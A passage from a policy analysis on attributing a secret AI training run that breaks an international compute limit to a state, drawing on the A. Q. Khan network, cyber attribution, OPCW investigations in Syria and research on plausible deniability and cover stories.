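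The proposal would fit the invented case quite well, although it is not about compute agreements. The firm in State C runs both the building and the machines, so it can switch them off. A verifier could ask State C for the tenant's file, the date the firm reported anything suspicious, and the law that required the firm to identify its tenant. These are much easier to check than a secret order. If State C had no such law, or never enforced it, the verifier might have a case against State C without learning who had wanted the model.

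However, a government could also use good rules to hide its involvement. Even if State C required every check Luo lists and the firm carried them all out, an intermediary with false papers might still pass. State C would then have met its duty, and the verifier would again have to look for instructions from State B. The proposal would be most effective against states that are careless or deliberately ignore violations, and less so against a state that secretly helps the tenant while keeping its paperwork in order.

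### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear sales show how hard it can be to tell a state's conduct from that of a man who works for it. Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory at Kahuta until 2001. From the late 1980s, he and a group of foreign businessmen sold the technology abroad. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, ordered 10,000 of a better model, and got drawings of a nuclear weapon. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

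In October 2003, American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December and handed over documents that exposed its suppliers. On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television, took full responsibility and said the government had never authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The government denied any role and refused to let foreign investigators question him.

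Under the 2001 articles, Pakistan could be responsible for Khan's sales even without having authorised them. Because Khan ran a state laboratory, attribution would depend on whether he acted in an official capacity, as the officers in the Caire case did. He sold his laboratory's designs and some of its equipment, which he could obtain only because of his position. But he made money from the deals, his partners were private traders, and much of the equipment for Libya came from workshops outside Pakistan. Some of the Libyan work also continued after he lost his post. A court might have attributed the early transfers to Pakistan and treated much of the Libyan business as private.

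Attributing the trafficking to Pakistan would not have been enough for a legal claim. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not bind it. The Security Council did not require all states to act against such trafficking until late April 2004, nearly three months after the confession.

Scholars disagree on how far the state was behind the network. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, classifies the transfers as state-sponsored in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). In *Eating Grass* (2012), Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked on nuclear policy for Pakistan's military, puts more weight on the laboratory head's unusual freedom. That freedom is consistent with both readings. A programme that has to hide its purchases needs secret budgets and little scrutiny, which also make private sales possible.

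The other evidence is ambiguous too. A former Pentagon official recalled that Pakistan's army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, had threatened in 1990 to share nuclear technology with Iran if American aid stopped. Beg denied it. Pakistan acquired North Korean missiles in the 1990s, which suggests it traded centrifuges for them, but Pakistan says it paid cash. The pardon is also weak evidence. The government may have pardoned Khan to keep him quiet, but even an innocent government would have hesitated to imprison a man whom many Pakistanis regarded as the father of their bomb.

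In 2008, Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Musharraf's spokesman denied this. Khan died in 2021 without testifying in a public trial.

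## How strong is the case against a state, and can it be shown to others?

A. Q. Khan confessed and later retracted his confession, and nobody outside Pakistan could check either statement against the government's files. A verifier investigating the training run in State C would have a similar problem, because it would have plenty of evidence about machines and money but little about what officials told one another. If it did learn that officials had ordered the run, it might be unable to show other governments how it knew.

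### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Question it helps most with | What it usually leaves open | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: power readings, network records, failed re-runs | Was there a violation? | Who ordered the run | Yes, if they trust the instruments |
| Access: login records, door logs, camera footage | Who had access to the machines? | Whether those people acted for someone else | Partly, since a suspect may keep the records |
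| Procurement: orders, serial numbers, leases | Who owned or rented the chips? | Whom an intermediary was working for | Yes, if the companies cooperate |
| Financial: bank transfers, grants, accounts | Who paid, and sometimes whether a government did | Whether the payer wanted this particular run | Rarely without help from banks or courts |
| Witnesses: staff, defectors, whistleblowers | What managers knew, and who gave orders | Whether the witness is honest and well informed | Sometimes, by questioning the witness |
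| Intercepted communications | Did a government direct or tolerate it? | Whether the recording is genuine and complete | Seldom without exposing the source |

Evidence of a government's orders comes mainly from witnesses and intercepted communications, the kinds of evidence that outsiders find hardest to check. Evidence that is easier to check is still useful for testing them. If power readings show that the run began on 3 March, a witness who describes a meeting about it on 10 April has the date wrong or is describing something else.

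### How investigators combine it

Investigators of cyber attacks also have to trace activity on machines to a government, and they have had far more practice. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts examine code, network addresses and other traces to find out how an intruder got in. On the operational layer, they add other information, such as what preparation the attack required, and develop competing explanations. On the strategic layer, senior officials decide who was responsible and why, ideally after carefully checking the analysis for mistakes. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, because analysts can rarely infer a motive from code.

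In the invented case, technical analysts would work out when the run began and how large it was. Operational analysts might then compare three explanations: the company trained a model to sell, it sublet the chips to a hidden customer, or a ministry ordered the run. If the company had neither sold nor used the model after a year, the commercial explanation would become less likely.

Rid and Buchanan use "aperture", a term borrowed from intelligence agencies, for the range of sources available to investigators. A wide aperture helps most in determining who gave the orders. In 1998, American officials discovered a series of computer break-ins, later known as Moonlight Maze, at the Defense Department, NASA and other institutions. Investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted signals, human sources and even old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for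 newly installed communications equipment. These other sources let them attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

A single person can also link a machine to an organisation. In 2014, the security company CrowdStrike traced an intruder's nickname to Chen Ping, found photographs he had posted online, and used them to identify a military building in Shanghai. The equivalent in State C would be finding that the engineer who started the training job was on a ministry's payroll. Rid and Buchanan found CrowdStrike's evidence convincing, though they note that other leading security companies are more sceptical of this kind of research.

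They also warn that investigators may find what they expect to find. In their hypothetical example, Saudi officials trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran was behind it. A verifier that already considers State B a cheat could likewise blame its government for a company's violation without enough evidence. One safeguard is to have a second team repeat the whole analysis.

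States have become better at attributing cyber attacks, and *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021) points out that, contrary to conventional wisdom, they have attributed many of the significant ones. Hackers often reuse software and servers, so an old case can help to solve a new one. But a government that secretly broke a compute limit might do so only once, and investigators would then have no earlier case to compare it with.

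### Multiplying the steps

The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly confidence can fall between the alarm and the charge. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| The run broke the limit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The firm operating the data centre knew | 0.90 | 0.86 |
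| The company from State B was the user | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| State B's government directed the run | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The full charge has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 0.44. The charge is therefore probably false, even though the verifier is nearly certain that somebody broke the limit and thinks each further claim is more likely than not. It is still the most likely single explanation. The next most likely, at about 0.29, is that everything else is true but the company acted without its government's direction.

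Better sensors would help little, because even complete certainty about the violation would raise the probability of the whole charge only from 44% to 46%. Raising the last of the four probabilities from 0.60 to 0.90 would bring it to 65%. For the whole charge to be 90% likely, the four probabilities would have to average about 0.97.

The verifier could also make a narrower accusation. State B's government might have directed the run without the local firm's knowledge, so a case against State B does not need the claim about the firm. If dropping that claim left the other probabilities unchanged, the combined probability would be 48%. Accusing only the company, and saying nothing about its government, would be safer still.

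Rid and Buchanan argue that nobody can fully calculate or automate attribution, and that formal models of cyber security can suggest a precision that isn't there. This objection applies most to the 0.60 in the calculation. A verifier can measure how often its sensors raise false alarms, but it has no record of similar cases showing how often companies acted on orders. If the true figure is between 0.40 and 0.80, the overall probability is between 29% and 58%. The calculation is therefore better for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether the state is responsible.

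Rid and Buchanan note that investigations sometimes start with intelligence that arrives before any technical warning. An intercepted message in which an official told the company to exceed the limit, for example, would support the claims about the violation, the user and the government all at once, so investigators would not have to build the case step by step from sensor data.

### Planted evidence

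Planted evidence is evidence that someone leaves on purpose to make another party look responsible. Suppose investigators find a login to the training job from a network address belonging to one of State B's ministries. They think there is a 40% chance of finding such a login if the government directed the run and a 5% chance if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 8. If they started from even odds, the odds are now 8 to 1, or an 89% probability that the government directed the run.

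Now suppose a third state wants State B to be blamed and could have faked the login. The chance of seeing this clue if State B's government is innocent rises from 5% to 20%. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability that the government is guilty falls to 67%.

State B's competence matters too. A careful government would have hidden its address, so the chance of finding the login if State B was guilty might be only 10%, half the chance if it was innocent. The login would then count slightly in State B's favour, reducing the probability that it was guilty from 50% to 33%.

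In the four-step calculation, if nobody could have planted the login, it would raise the last probability from 0.60 to 0.92 and the probability of the full charge from 44% to about two-thirds. If there were a serious risk of framing, the probability of the full charge would rise only to 55%. More clues of the same kind may not help, because anyone who could fake one login could probably fake many.

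State B would claim that somebody had framed it, whether or not this was true. The claim deserves weight only if some other party had a motive, access to the logs, and enough knowledge to fake them convincingly. A planted login would also have to match records the forger couldn't change, such as hashes of the network traffic recorded at the time.

Clues that are harder to fake are generally better evidence. Rid and Buchanan give working hours as an example of a clue that is easy to fake. In 2014, American prosecutors supported charges against five Chinese officers partly by showing that the hackers' control servers were active during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. Anyone willing to work odd hours could imitate this pattern. Language is also fairly easy to fake, though analysts still look for slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use.

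By contrast, building Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took detailed knowledge of the plant and probably tests on centrifuges of the same type, which few governments could have managed. In State C, a forger could cheaply put a ministry's address in a log, but making the ministry appear to have paid for the run would take control of a ministry account and roughly $43 million. A rival government might still think that worthwhile if it badly wanted the agreement to collapse.

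### What an accuser gives away

If the verifier published a recording of an official ordering the run, State B would find out which telephone or office was bugged. If the information came from a person, publishing it could get that person killed.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but keep quiet to protect their sources and methods. They propose an international organisation that can keep secrets, so it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without sharing it widely. Using data on disclosures to the IAEA, they found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They return to the argument in the chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* of a 2020 book. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*,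 also considers such sharing critical to verification, although it is risky for both the intelligence agencies and the organisation.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the solution gives influence to governments with good intelligence and conflicts with the ideal of transparency. Under a compute agreement, the United States and China would probably supply most of the secret evidence, mainly about each other. An honest organisation could check every file it received and still end up with a one-sided picture. Smaller members would also have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

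Keeping evidence secret can weaken an accuser's public case, as happened in the dispute over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation. According to a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, Russia denied that the missile in question existed until the United States released information about it, and then said it complied with the treaty. Russian officials also argued that the lack of American proof meant there was no violation. The United States gave no concrete public explanation of its accusation until November 2018, partly because it wanted to protect its sources.

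NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation soon afterwards, so Washington was able to persuade its allies despite the secrecy. But the dispute was only about whether the missile broke the treaty, not about whose it was. An accuser in the hypothetical case would also have to reveal how it knew that a government was behind a private company.

Rid and Buchanan think governments underestimate the benefits of publishing their evidence. Details make an accusation more credible, let outside experts find mistakes or further clues, and help other potential victims protect themselves. But a published intercept can mislead people. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government that remembers this may reasonably be more skeptical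 of the next such recording.

States may stay silent about a violation to protect the rule itself, as well as to protect their sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because states learn how often others break it and feel more threatened by those who do. They found that the United States kept some nuclear violations quiet for this reason.

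### What an innocent state would have to reveal

A wrongly accused government may be unable to clear itself without giving away secrets of its own. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine this problem for 24 military technologies, asking how easily each one's military uses can be told apart from its civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need a close look if the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, that close look reveals things unrelated to the treaty, as when inspectors checking a shipyard for battleships see other secret vessels.

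Technologies that look alike in civilian and military use and also have a wide range of uses fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states have almost never managed to agree on limits. Drones, cyber weapons and space technology are examples. Nuclear technology can also look alike in civilian and military use, but it has fewer uses, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections.

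AI chips seem to belong in the dead zone, since the same data centre can serve a bank and a weapons laboratory on the same day. A compute agreement might avoid part of the problem by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Re-running logged work on jointly guarded machines could also let an operator show what its chips did without handing over its models.

None of this would help State B show that its ministers did not order the run. It might have to open its ministries' correspondence, secret budgets and intelligence files to do that, and an accuser could still say that the order was in a file the accuser had not seen. Most innocent governments would refuse. If 80% of innocent governments and 95% of guilty ones would refuse, a refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. State B could more easily let investigators read the company's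 accounts and question its directors, which might at least reveal a commercial motive.

### Syria: investigators who could not name a culprit

The chemical attacks in Syria are probably the best example of an international body trying to show that a government broke an arms control treaty. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Salih (2026) in *سوريا تسلم منظمة "حظر الكيميائي" 60 ألف وثيقة وتسهل زيارة 32 موقعا*. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month. By August 2014, Syria's declared stockpile was gone, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty.

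The attacks continued. The OPCW had set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but the mission had no authority to say who. In its reports, it sometimes came close to identifying the attacker. Witnesses described helicopters dropping chlorine, and only the government and its allies were flying helicopters, but the mission had to leave readers to conclude that one of them was responsible.

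In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW mechanism that could identify the culprits. Over the next two years, the mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed the Islamic State group (ISIS) for two mustard gas attacks.

At Khan Shaykhun, chemical traces in the sarin matched Syria's stocks of one of its ingredients, and the investigators concluded that a bomb dropped from an aircraft had made the crater. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town or taken samples at the airbase from which the aircraft had supposedly flown, and suggested that an explosion on the ground could have made the crater. The investigators replied that a visit would have been dangerous, and of limited use because people had since disturbed the site. They also disclosed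 that hospital records showed dozens of patients arriving before the attack. They could not tell whether this was bad record-keeping or a sign of staging, but judged that it did not outweigh the other evidence.

Russia vetoed a renewal of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism reported on Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more attempts on 16 and 17 November, and the mandate expired. A rival Russian draft, which would have required the investigators to visit the site, received too few votes to pass.

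### An attribution team without a veto

No member of the OPCW has a veto in its conference. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 and the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, Britain called a special session to give the organisation the power to attribute attacks. CSIS reports that 82 states voted in favour and 24, including Russia, China and Syria, voted against. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters cited an article of the Chemical Weapons Convention that makes the conference responsible for reviewing compliance.

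The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. According to its fifth report, OPCW (2026), the team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the convention. It establishes who did what, and leaves the legal consequences to the OPCW's member states and the courts. It names those it has "reasonable grounds" to believe were responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

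| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | The Syrian air force dropped sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | ISIS used mustard gas |
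| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine, injuring at least 35 people |

For Kafr Zeita, the team assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files, along with satellite images, weather data and laboratory results. It also had the remains of a gas cylinder, which the Fact-Finding Mission had received in April 2017, about six months after the attack. Somebody could have planted the cylinder or tampered with it during those months. The team therefore studied corrosion inside the cylinder, changes in its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, and used the chemical data to test whether the attack had been staged. It concluded that a helicopter operating under an army formation called the Tiger Forces had dropped the cylinder.

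Linking the weapon to the state was unusually simple in these cases. An air force is an organ of the state, so the team did not have to prove that Syria's president knew about each flight. A verifier in the invented case would trace rented chips to a private company and would still have to connect that company to its government.

### Objections and replies

Syria's foreign ministry dismissed the Saraqib report as "fabricated" and denied that Syria had used poison gas in any town (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). According to its reports, the OPCW team examined the government's explanations and asked for supporting information, but never obtained anything concrete.

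The dispute over Douma was more serious. Russian and Syrian officials first gave several incompatible accounts, including that no chemical attack had happened and that jihadists were responsible. In 2019, leaked documents revealed that two inspectors disagreed with the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion that the evidence pointed to chlorine. One of them, the engineer Ian Henderson, thought somebody had probably placed the two cylinders by hand.

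An OPCW inquiry found that the two men had misrepresented their roles in the investigation and deliberately breached confidentiality. CSIS treats the episode mainly as a Russian disinformation success and presents the inquiry's findings as the answer to the two men, but a breach of confidentiality has no bearing on how the cylinders got there. The attribution team gave a better answer. It investigated Douma again, considered whether the attack had been staged, and concluded in January 2023 that the Syrian air force was responsible. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the team identified four alleged perpetrators but kept their names secret.

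Transcend Media Service's *'Highly Protected': OPCW Confirms It Buried Critical Evidence in Syria*, a strongly partisan article, claims that the OPCW consulted German toxicologists who doubted the official account, then concealed both the consultation and their opinion. If so, the OPCW made its conclusion easier to attack, even if the conclusion was right. The mechanism set a better example in its handling of the hospital records at Khan Shaykhun, because critics could not accuse it of hiding the records.

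### After Assad

When President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, his opponents gained control of Syria's records. The new government gave the team full access to the country, and Kafr Zeita became its first investigation with Syrian cooperation. The Fact-Finding Mission resumed work inside Syria in November 2025, according to a later OPCW report (2026). The Kafr Zeita findings came out in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack. In a statement from its diplomatic service, the European Union accepted them and condemned the use of chemical weapons (EEAS, *Syria*, 2026).

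In May 2026, inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, argues that the finds strengthen the link between Assad's weapons programme and particular attacks. They make it much harder to believe that his government gave up all its chemical weapons in 2014. But a stockpile doesn't show who ordered a given flight. Investigators still need to authenticate any documents that do, because the new government has an obvious interest in blaming the old one. The record may also stay incomplete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today in May that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would be possible.

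Russia remained unconvinced, and its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*. By November, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and given inspectors access to witnesses and previously closed sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

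## What does a state gain by denying a violation that others suspect?

A denial can be useful without being convincing. Bashar al-Assad's government kept denying chemical attacks after international investigators had blamed its air force for several of them, though it can hardly have expected to persuade the investigators. A government accused of breaking a compute agreement might also keep denying the violation long after most people had stopped believing the denial.

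### Whom does the denial protect?

*Revisiting plausible deniability* (Poznansky, 2022) distinguishes two models of deniability. In the state model, a government hides its role in an operation from other countries. In the executive model, officials shield the head of government from blame by distancing the leader from subordinates' actions. John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, did this in the 1980s. He later told Congress that he had not asked Reagan about secretly funding the contras with profits from arms sales to Iran because he wanted Reagan to be able to deny knowing about it.

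In the invented case, State B could use the state model by saying that the company renting chips in State C had acted alone. It would prepare by paying through intermediaries and keeping its officials out of the company's records. The executive model would suit a case where a ministry had obviously run the training itself. State B's president would say that the minister had never told her, and her aides would have made sure that no briefing paper showed she knew.

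Blaming the minister would concede the state's legal responsibility, because a ministry's acts count as the state's even when it disobeys orders. But the president could dismiss the minister, shut down the data centre and keep negotiating with governments that would prefer not to accuse her of lying. A government can also start by denying that the state was involved and, if that fails, deny only that its leader was. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) cites the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton, who wrote that the United States designed its early covert actions so that the government could deny involvement or, failing that, the president could.

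Poznansky finds that many sources can expose the truth in the state model, but few can in the executive model. A bank, an engineer or a rival's intelligence service might reveal that State B's government was involved, but perhaps only two or three aides would know what the president had heard.

### What an unconvincing denial can achieve

Cormac and Aldrich distinguish between whether others can see who is behind an act and whether the state acknowledges it. British officials drew this distinction in 1964, calling an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's role, and "deniable" if there was some evidence of it but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's covert war against Egyptian interests in Yemen was not untraceable, because President Nasser of Egypt knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

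An unconvincing denial can spare the accuser from having to respond. If State B admitted breaking the limit and said it would do so again, the other members would have to punish it or show that the limit meant little. If it denied the violation, they could ask for more inspections and keep the agreement going. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) compare this to a professor who forbids outside reading in class. The professor can pretend not to notice a student's phone but would find it harder to ignore a student who holds up a newspaper.

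Doubt also gives other countries a reason not to join sanctions. A country that depends on trade with State B may want to stay out, and inconclusive evidence is easier to defend publicly as a reason than a wish to protect its exports.

Finally, a government that denies a violation avoids openly rejecting the rule. When Russia denied violating the INF Treaty, for example, it did not claim a right to exceed the treaty's limits. Under a compute agreement, this could be the largest benefit of denial. State B would gain most from a secret training run if its rivals kept obeying the limit, and an open violation would give them a reason to stop.

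### What survey experiments have found

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a denial reduces the pressure to respond. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* describes one that Pischedda and Cheon ran in May 2022 with 854 US residents. Participants read a fictional story about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. In the story, Russia had warned NATO to stop the supplies, and intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but could not rule out an accident. Each participant read one of two randomly assigned versions, in which Russia either claimed or denied responsibility.

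*Does plausible deniability work?* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) found that the denial made no statistically significant difference to support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for war against Russian forces there. It also made people less willing to accept Russia's demand to stop the weapons. In this experiment, then, denial reduced the attacker's leverage somewhat and gave it no detectable protection. A modest protective effect is still possible, because with about 427 people in each group and opinion evenly split, a difference of less than about seven percentage points would usually not have been significant.

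In three experiments, Bloch and McManus did find that Americans were less supportive of escalation when an attacker denied responsibility than when it claimed the attack. Representative samples of the public read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, and all participants saw evidence of who was responsible. The different scenarios may explain why the studies disagree. Many Americans might oppose war with a nuclear power whatever Russia said, so a denial would have less effect.

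Bloch and McManus traced the effect to three causes. A denial made the attack seem less insulting and less of a challenge to America's reputation, and it left some people unsure who had done it. Reputation and uncertainty had the most consistent effects. The evidence for these causes is weaker than for the effect itself, because the experiments randomly assigned the denials but not people's reactions to them.

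Bystanders seem less sure than victims about who carried out an attack. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) told people about a terrorist attack that a fictional armed group had probably carried out but not claimed. They randomly varied whether the attack was on the person's own country or another one. Everyone had the same evidence, but people whose own country was the target were substantially more likely to name a culprit with confidence, partly because they were angrier. If governments react similarly, an attacker can let its target know who was responsible and still leave third countries in doubt.

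Even a state that is fairly sure who attacked it may not retaliate. After the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, the American government suspected al-Qaeda, but neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated, because the evidence was not conclusive.

### Has exposure made denial useless?

Journalists and amateur investigators now expose many operations that would once have stayed secret. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet 2025) describes how Bellingcat used leaked passport records to identify the Russian officers suspected of poisoning Sergei Skripal. Russian military intelligence had given its officers passports with consecutive numbers, which helped reporters link other operations to the same service. Reporters have also used shipping data and satellite images to track tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil, and much the same skills would help them track smuggled chips. Dennis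 Blair, US Director of National Intelligence in 2009 and 2010, dismissed plausible deniability as a relic of the Cold War.

Cormac and Aldrich agree that exposure has become more common, but reply that many Cold War operations were also open secrets, and governments continued them anyway. An unacknowledged act can show resolve without starting an open war. It can also delay the response of an alliance whose members must agree before acting, perhaps until the damage is done. In 2014, Russia denied that the soldiers in unmarked uniforms in Crimea were its own. According to de Buchet, hardly anyone abroad believed the denial, and Vladimir Putin admitted the truth a year later, after Russia had annexed Crimea.

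CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank, describes Russia's more recent attacks in Europe as a sustained campaign kept below the level that would provoke a military response. This suggests that exposure hasn't stopped such attacks, but it doesn't show that denial protects Russia, because governments might tolerate a small act of sabotage for being small, even if Russia openly admitted it.

Ambiguity also has drawbacks for the state that creates it. Cormac and Aldrich warn that it feeds rumours that nobody can control and may make conflict more likely in the long run. During the insurgency in Iraq, for example, people claimed that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to make Iraqis look bad.

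### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Sometimes the accuser prefers silence. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and the United States concealed its intelligence about this. The political scientist Austin Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were shooting at Americans, the public might have demanded a response against the Soviet Union itself. Carson calls such cooperation between enemies "tacit collusion". Cormac and Aldrich give an example from February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis.

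This is far from a general rule. Pischedda and colleagues point out that many targets publicly accuse their attackers, as Estonia did when it blamed Russia for the 2007 cyber attacks.

Under a compute agreement, a government that discovered a rival's secret training run might keep quiet because it wanted the agreement to survive, or because it was breaking the limit as well. Smaller members would then keep obeying a limit that both major powers knew was being broken. Keeping quiet would be easier if the evidence came from one country's spies than if an international verifier had recorded an alarm that every member could see.

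### When success needs an explanation

Even if nobody finds direct evidence of a violation, its results may give it away. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a leader who wants some outcome and can pursue it through public action, covert action, both or neither. An audience, such as voters or allied governments, objects to covert action. It sees any public action and whether the leader got the outcome, but it sees covert action only if somebody exposes it. It then decides whether to punish the leader. Joseph and Malis define an "unexplained success" as a case where the leader gets the outcome without visibly doing anything to bring it about.

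In a compute agreement, an unexplained success could be an AI model much better than the state's permitted computing should allow. Suppose other governments think there is a 30% chance that State B has a hidden training programme. Such a programme would have a 60% chance of producing a leading model, and without one the chance would be only 5%. State B could also announce a research programme to make training more efficient, which outsiders think would have a 50% chance of producing a leading model by itself. If a leading model then appears and nobody has exposed a hidden programme, the probability that there is one depends on how likely exposure was:

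| Chance of exposing a hidden programme | State B announced nothing | State B announced efficiency research |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 6% |
| 20% | 80% | 35% |

These invented numbers assume that State B is equally likely to have a hidden programme whether or not it announces the research, and that the two efforts succeed or fail independently. The lack of direct evidence is reassuring if a hidden programme would probably have been exposed. If exposure was unlikely, the lack of evidence means little, and a success looks very suspicious unless State B has another explanation for it.

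In Joseph and Malis' model, the leader takes this into account. If the risk of exposure is high enough, she avoids covert action. At a moderate risk, she sometimes acts covertly, and the audience is willing to attribute any success to luck. At a low risk, the audience stops giving her the benefit of the doubt, so she sometimes adds a public action as a cover story, though she privately expects it to be ineffective. A state that is very good at hiding its violations therefore has the greatest need for an innocent explanation.

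Public action makes the audience more suspicious until the outcome is known, and it works as cover only while the audience can't tell whether it was effective. Efficiency research would be good cover because outsiders find it hard to judge. Other developers could test whether a published method achieved the same result with the declared amount of computing, but if State B kept its method secret, that would prove little, because honest companies do the same.

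An innocent state can also suffer from this kind of reasoning. An earlier version of the paper, Joseph and Malis (2025), mentions a coup plot that Bulgaria's communist government foiled in 1950. The government inferred that the American ambassador was involved from American policy and his many contacts, and declared him unwelcome. The two countries broke off relations. Even 70 years later, Joseph and Malis know of no evidence that the United States took part.

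### Guatemala, 1954

Joseph and Malis' main case is the CIA operation that removed Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz. President Eisenhower authorised it in August 1953. The CIA trained and armed 480 Guatemalans, chose their leader, and spread propaganda to convince Arbenz's supporters that resistance was hopeless. Arbenz resigned on 27 June 1954.

While the CIA worked in secret, the administration drew attention to Guatemala. It pushed an anti-communist resolution through a regional conference in March 1954. In May, after Arbenz received a shipload of Czechoslovak weapons, Eisenhower expressed outrage and imposed a naval blockade. Yet officials had doubted that open pressure would work. The American ambassador had warned that economic sanctions would probably backfire, and a CIA document said the same of harsh speeches by American officials.

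Joseph and Malis argue that the public measures helped to provide an explanation for Arbenz's fall before it happened. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, worried that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". John Hill, an embassy official, told a Guatemalan contact that the United States was trying to fight communism by cooperating with other Latin American countries. He reported that he had wanted to give the impression that the United States had no plan to intervene. When Congress asked about covert involvement after the coup, the ambassador pointed to the blockade and regional diplomacy.

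Hill's report is the best evidence, because it states the purpose of mentioning the public measures. The blockade is more ambiguous, since it could also have kept weapons from Arbenz's army. In 1956, the historian Philip B. Taylor concluded that American diplomacy had helped bring Arbenz down but that evidence of American involvement in the plot was hard to find. The cover story may have convinced him, or the diplomacy may really have helped. Joseph and Malis chose the case because it matched the conditions of their model, so it shows that governments can think this way but not how often they do.

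### A hidden training run sends no message

Most of this research concerns acts meant to have an effect abroad. American law, as quoted in *Covert Action Reconsidered*, defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions in other countries. A coercive attack also has to convey a message. If Russia blew up a weapons depot to make NATO stop its deliveries, the attack would work only if NATO guessed who did it and why.

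State B makes no demand when it hides a training run, and it would prefer that nobody ever heard of the run. Pischedda and colleagues similarly distinguish coercion from espionage, some sabotage and preparations for a surprise, which usually work better if they stay secret. The finding that denial weakens an attacker's demands therefore doesn't apply here, and neither do most of the benefits of showing resolve. State B might let rivals suspect that it had a powerful model in order to deter them, but that would risk an investigation.

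The survey results may not transfer well to compute violations either. A training run kills nobody, so it would probably cause less anger and humiliation than an explosion, leaving less for a denial to reduce. But uncertainty should matter at least as much, because most members of the agreement would be bystanders, whom Pischedda and colleagues found slower to name a culprit.

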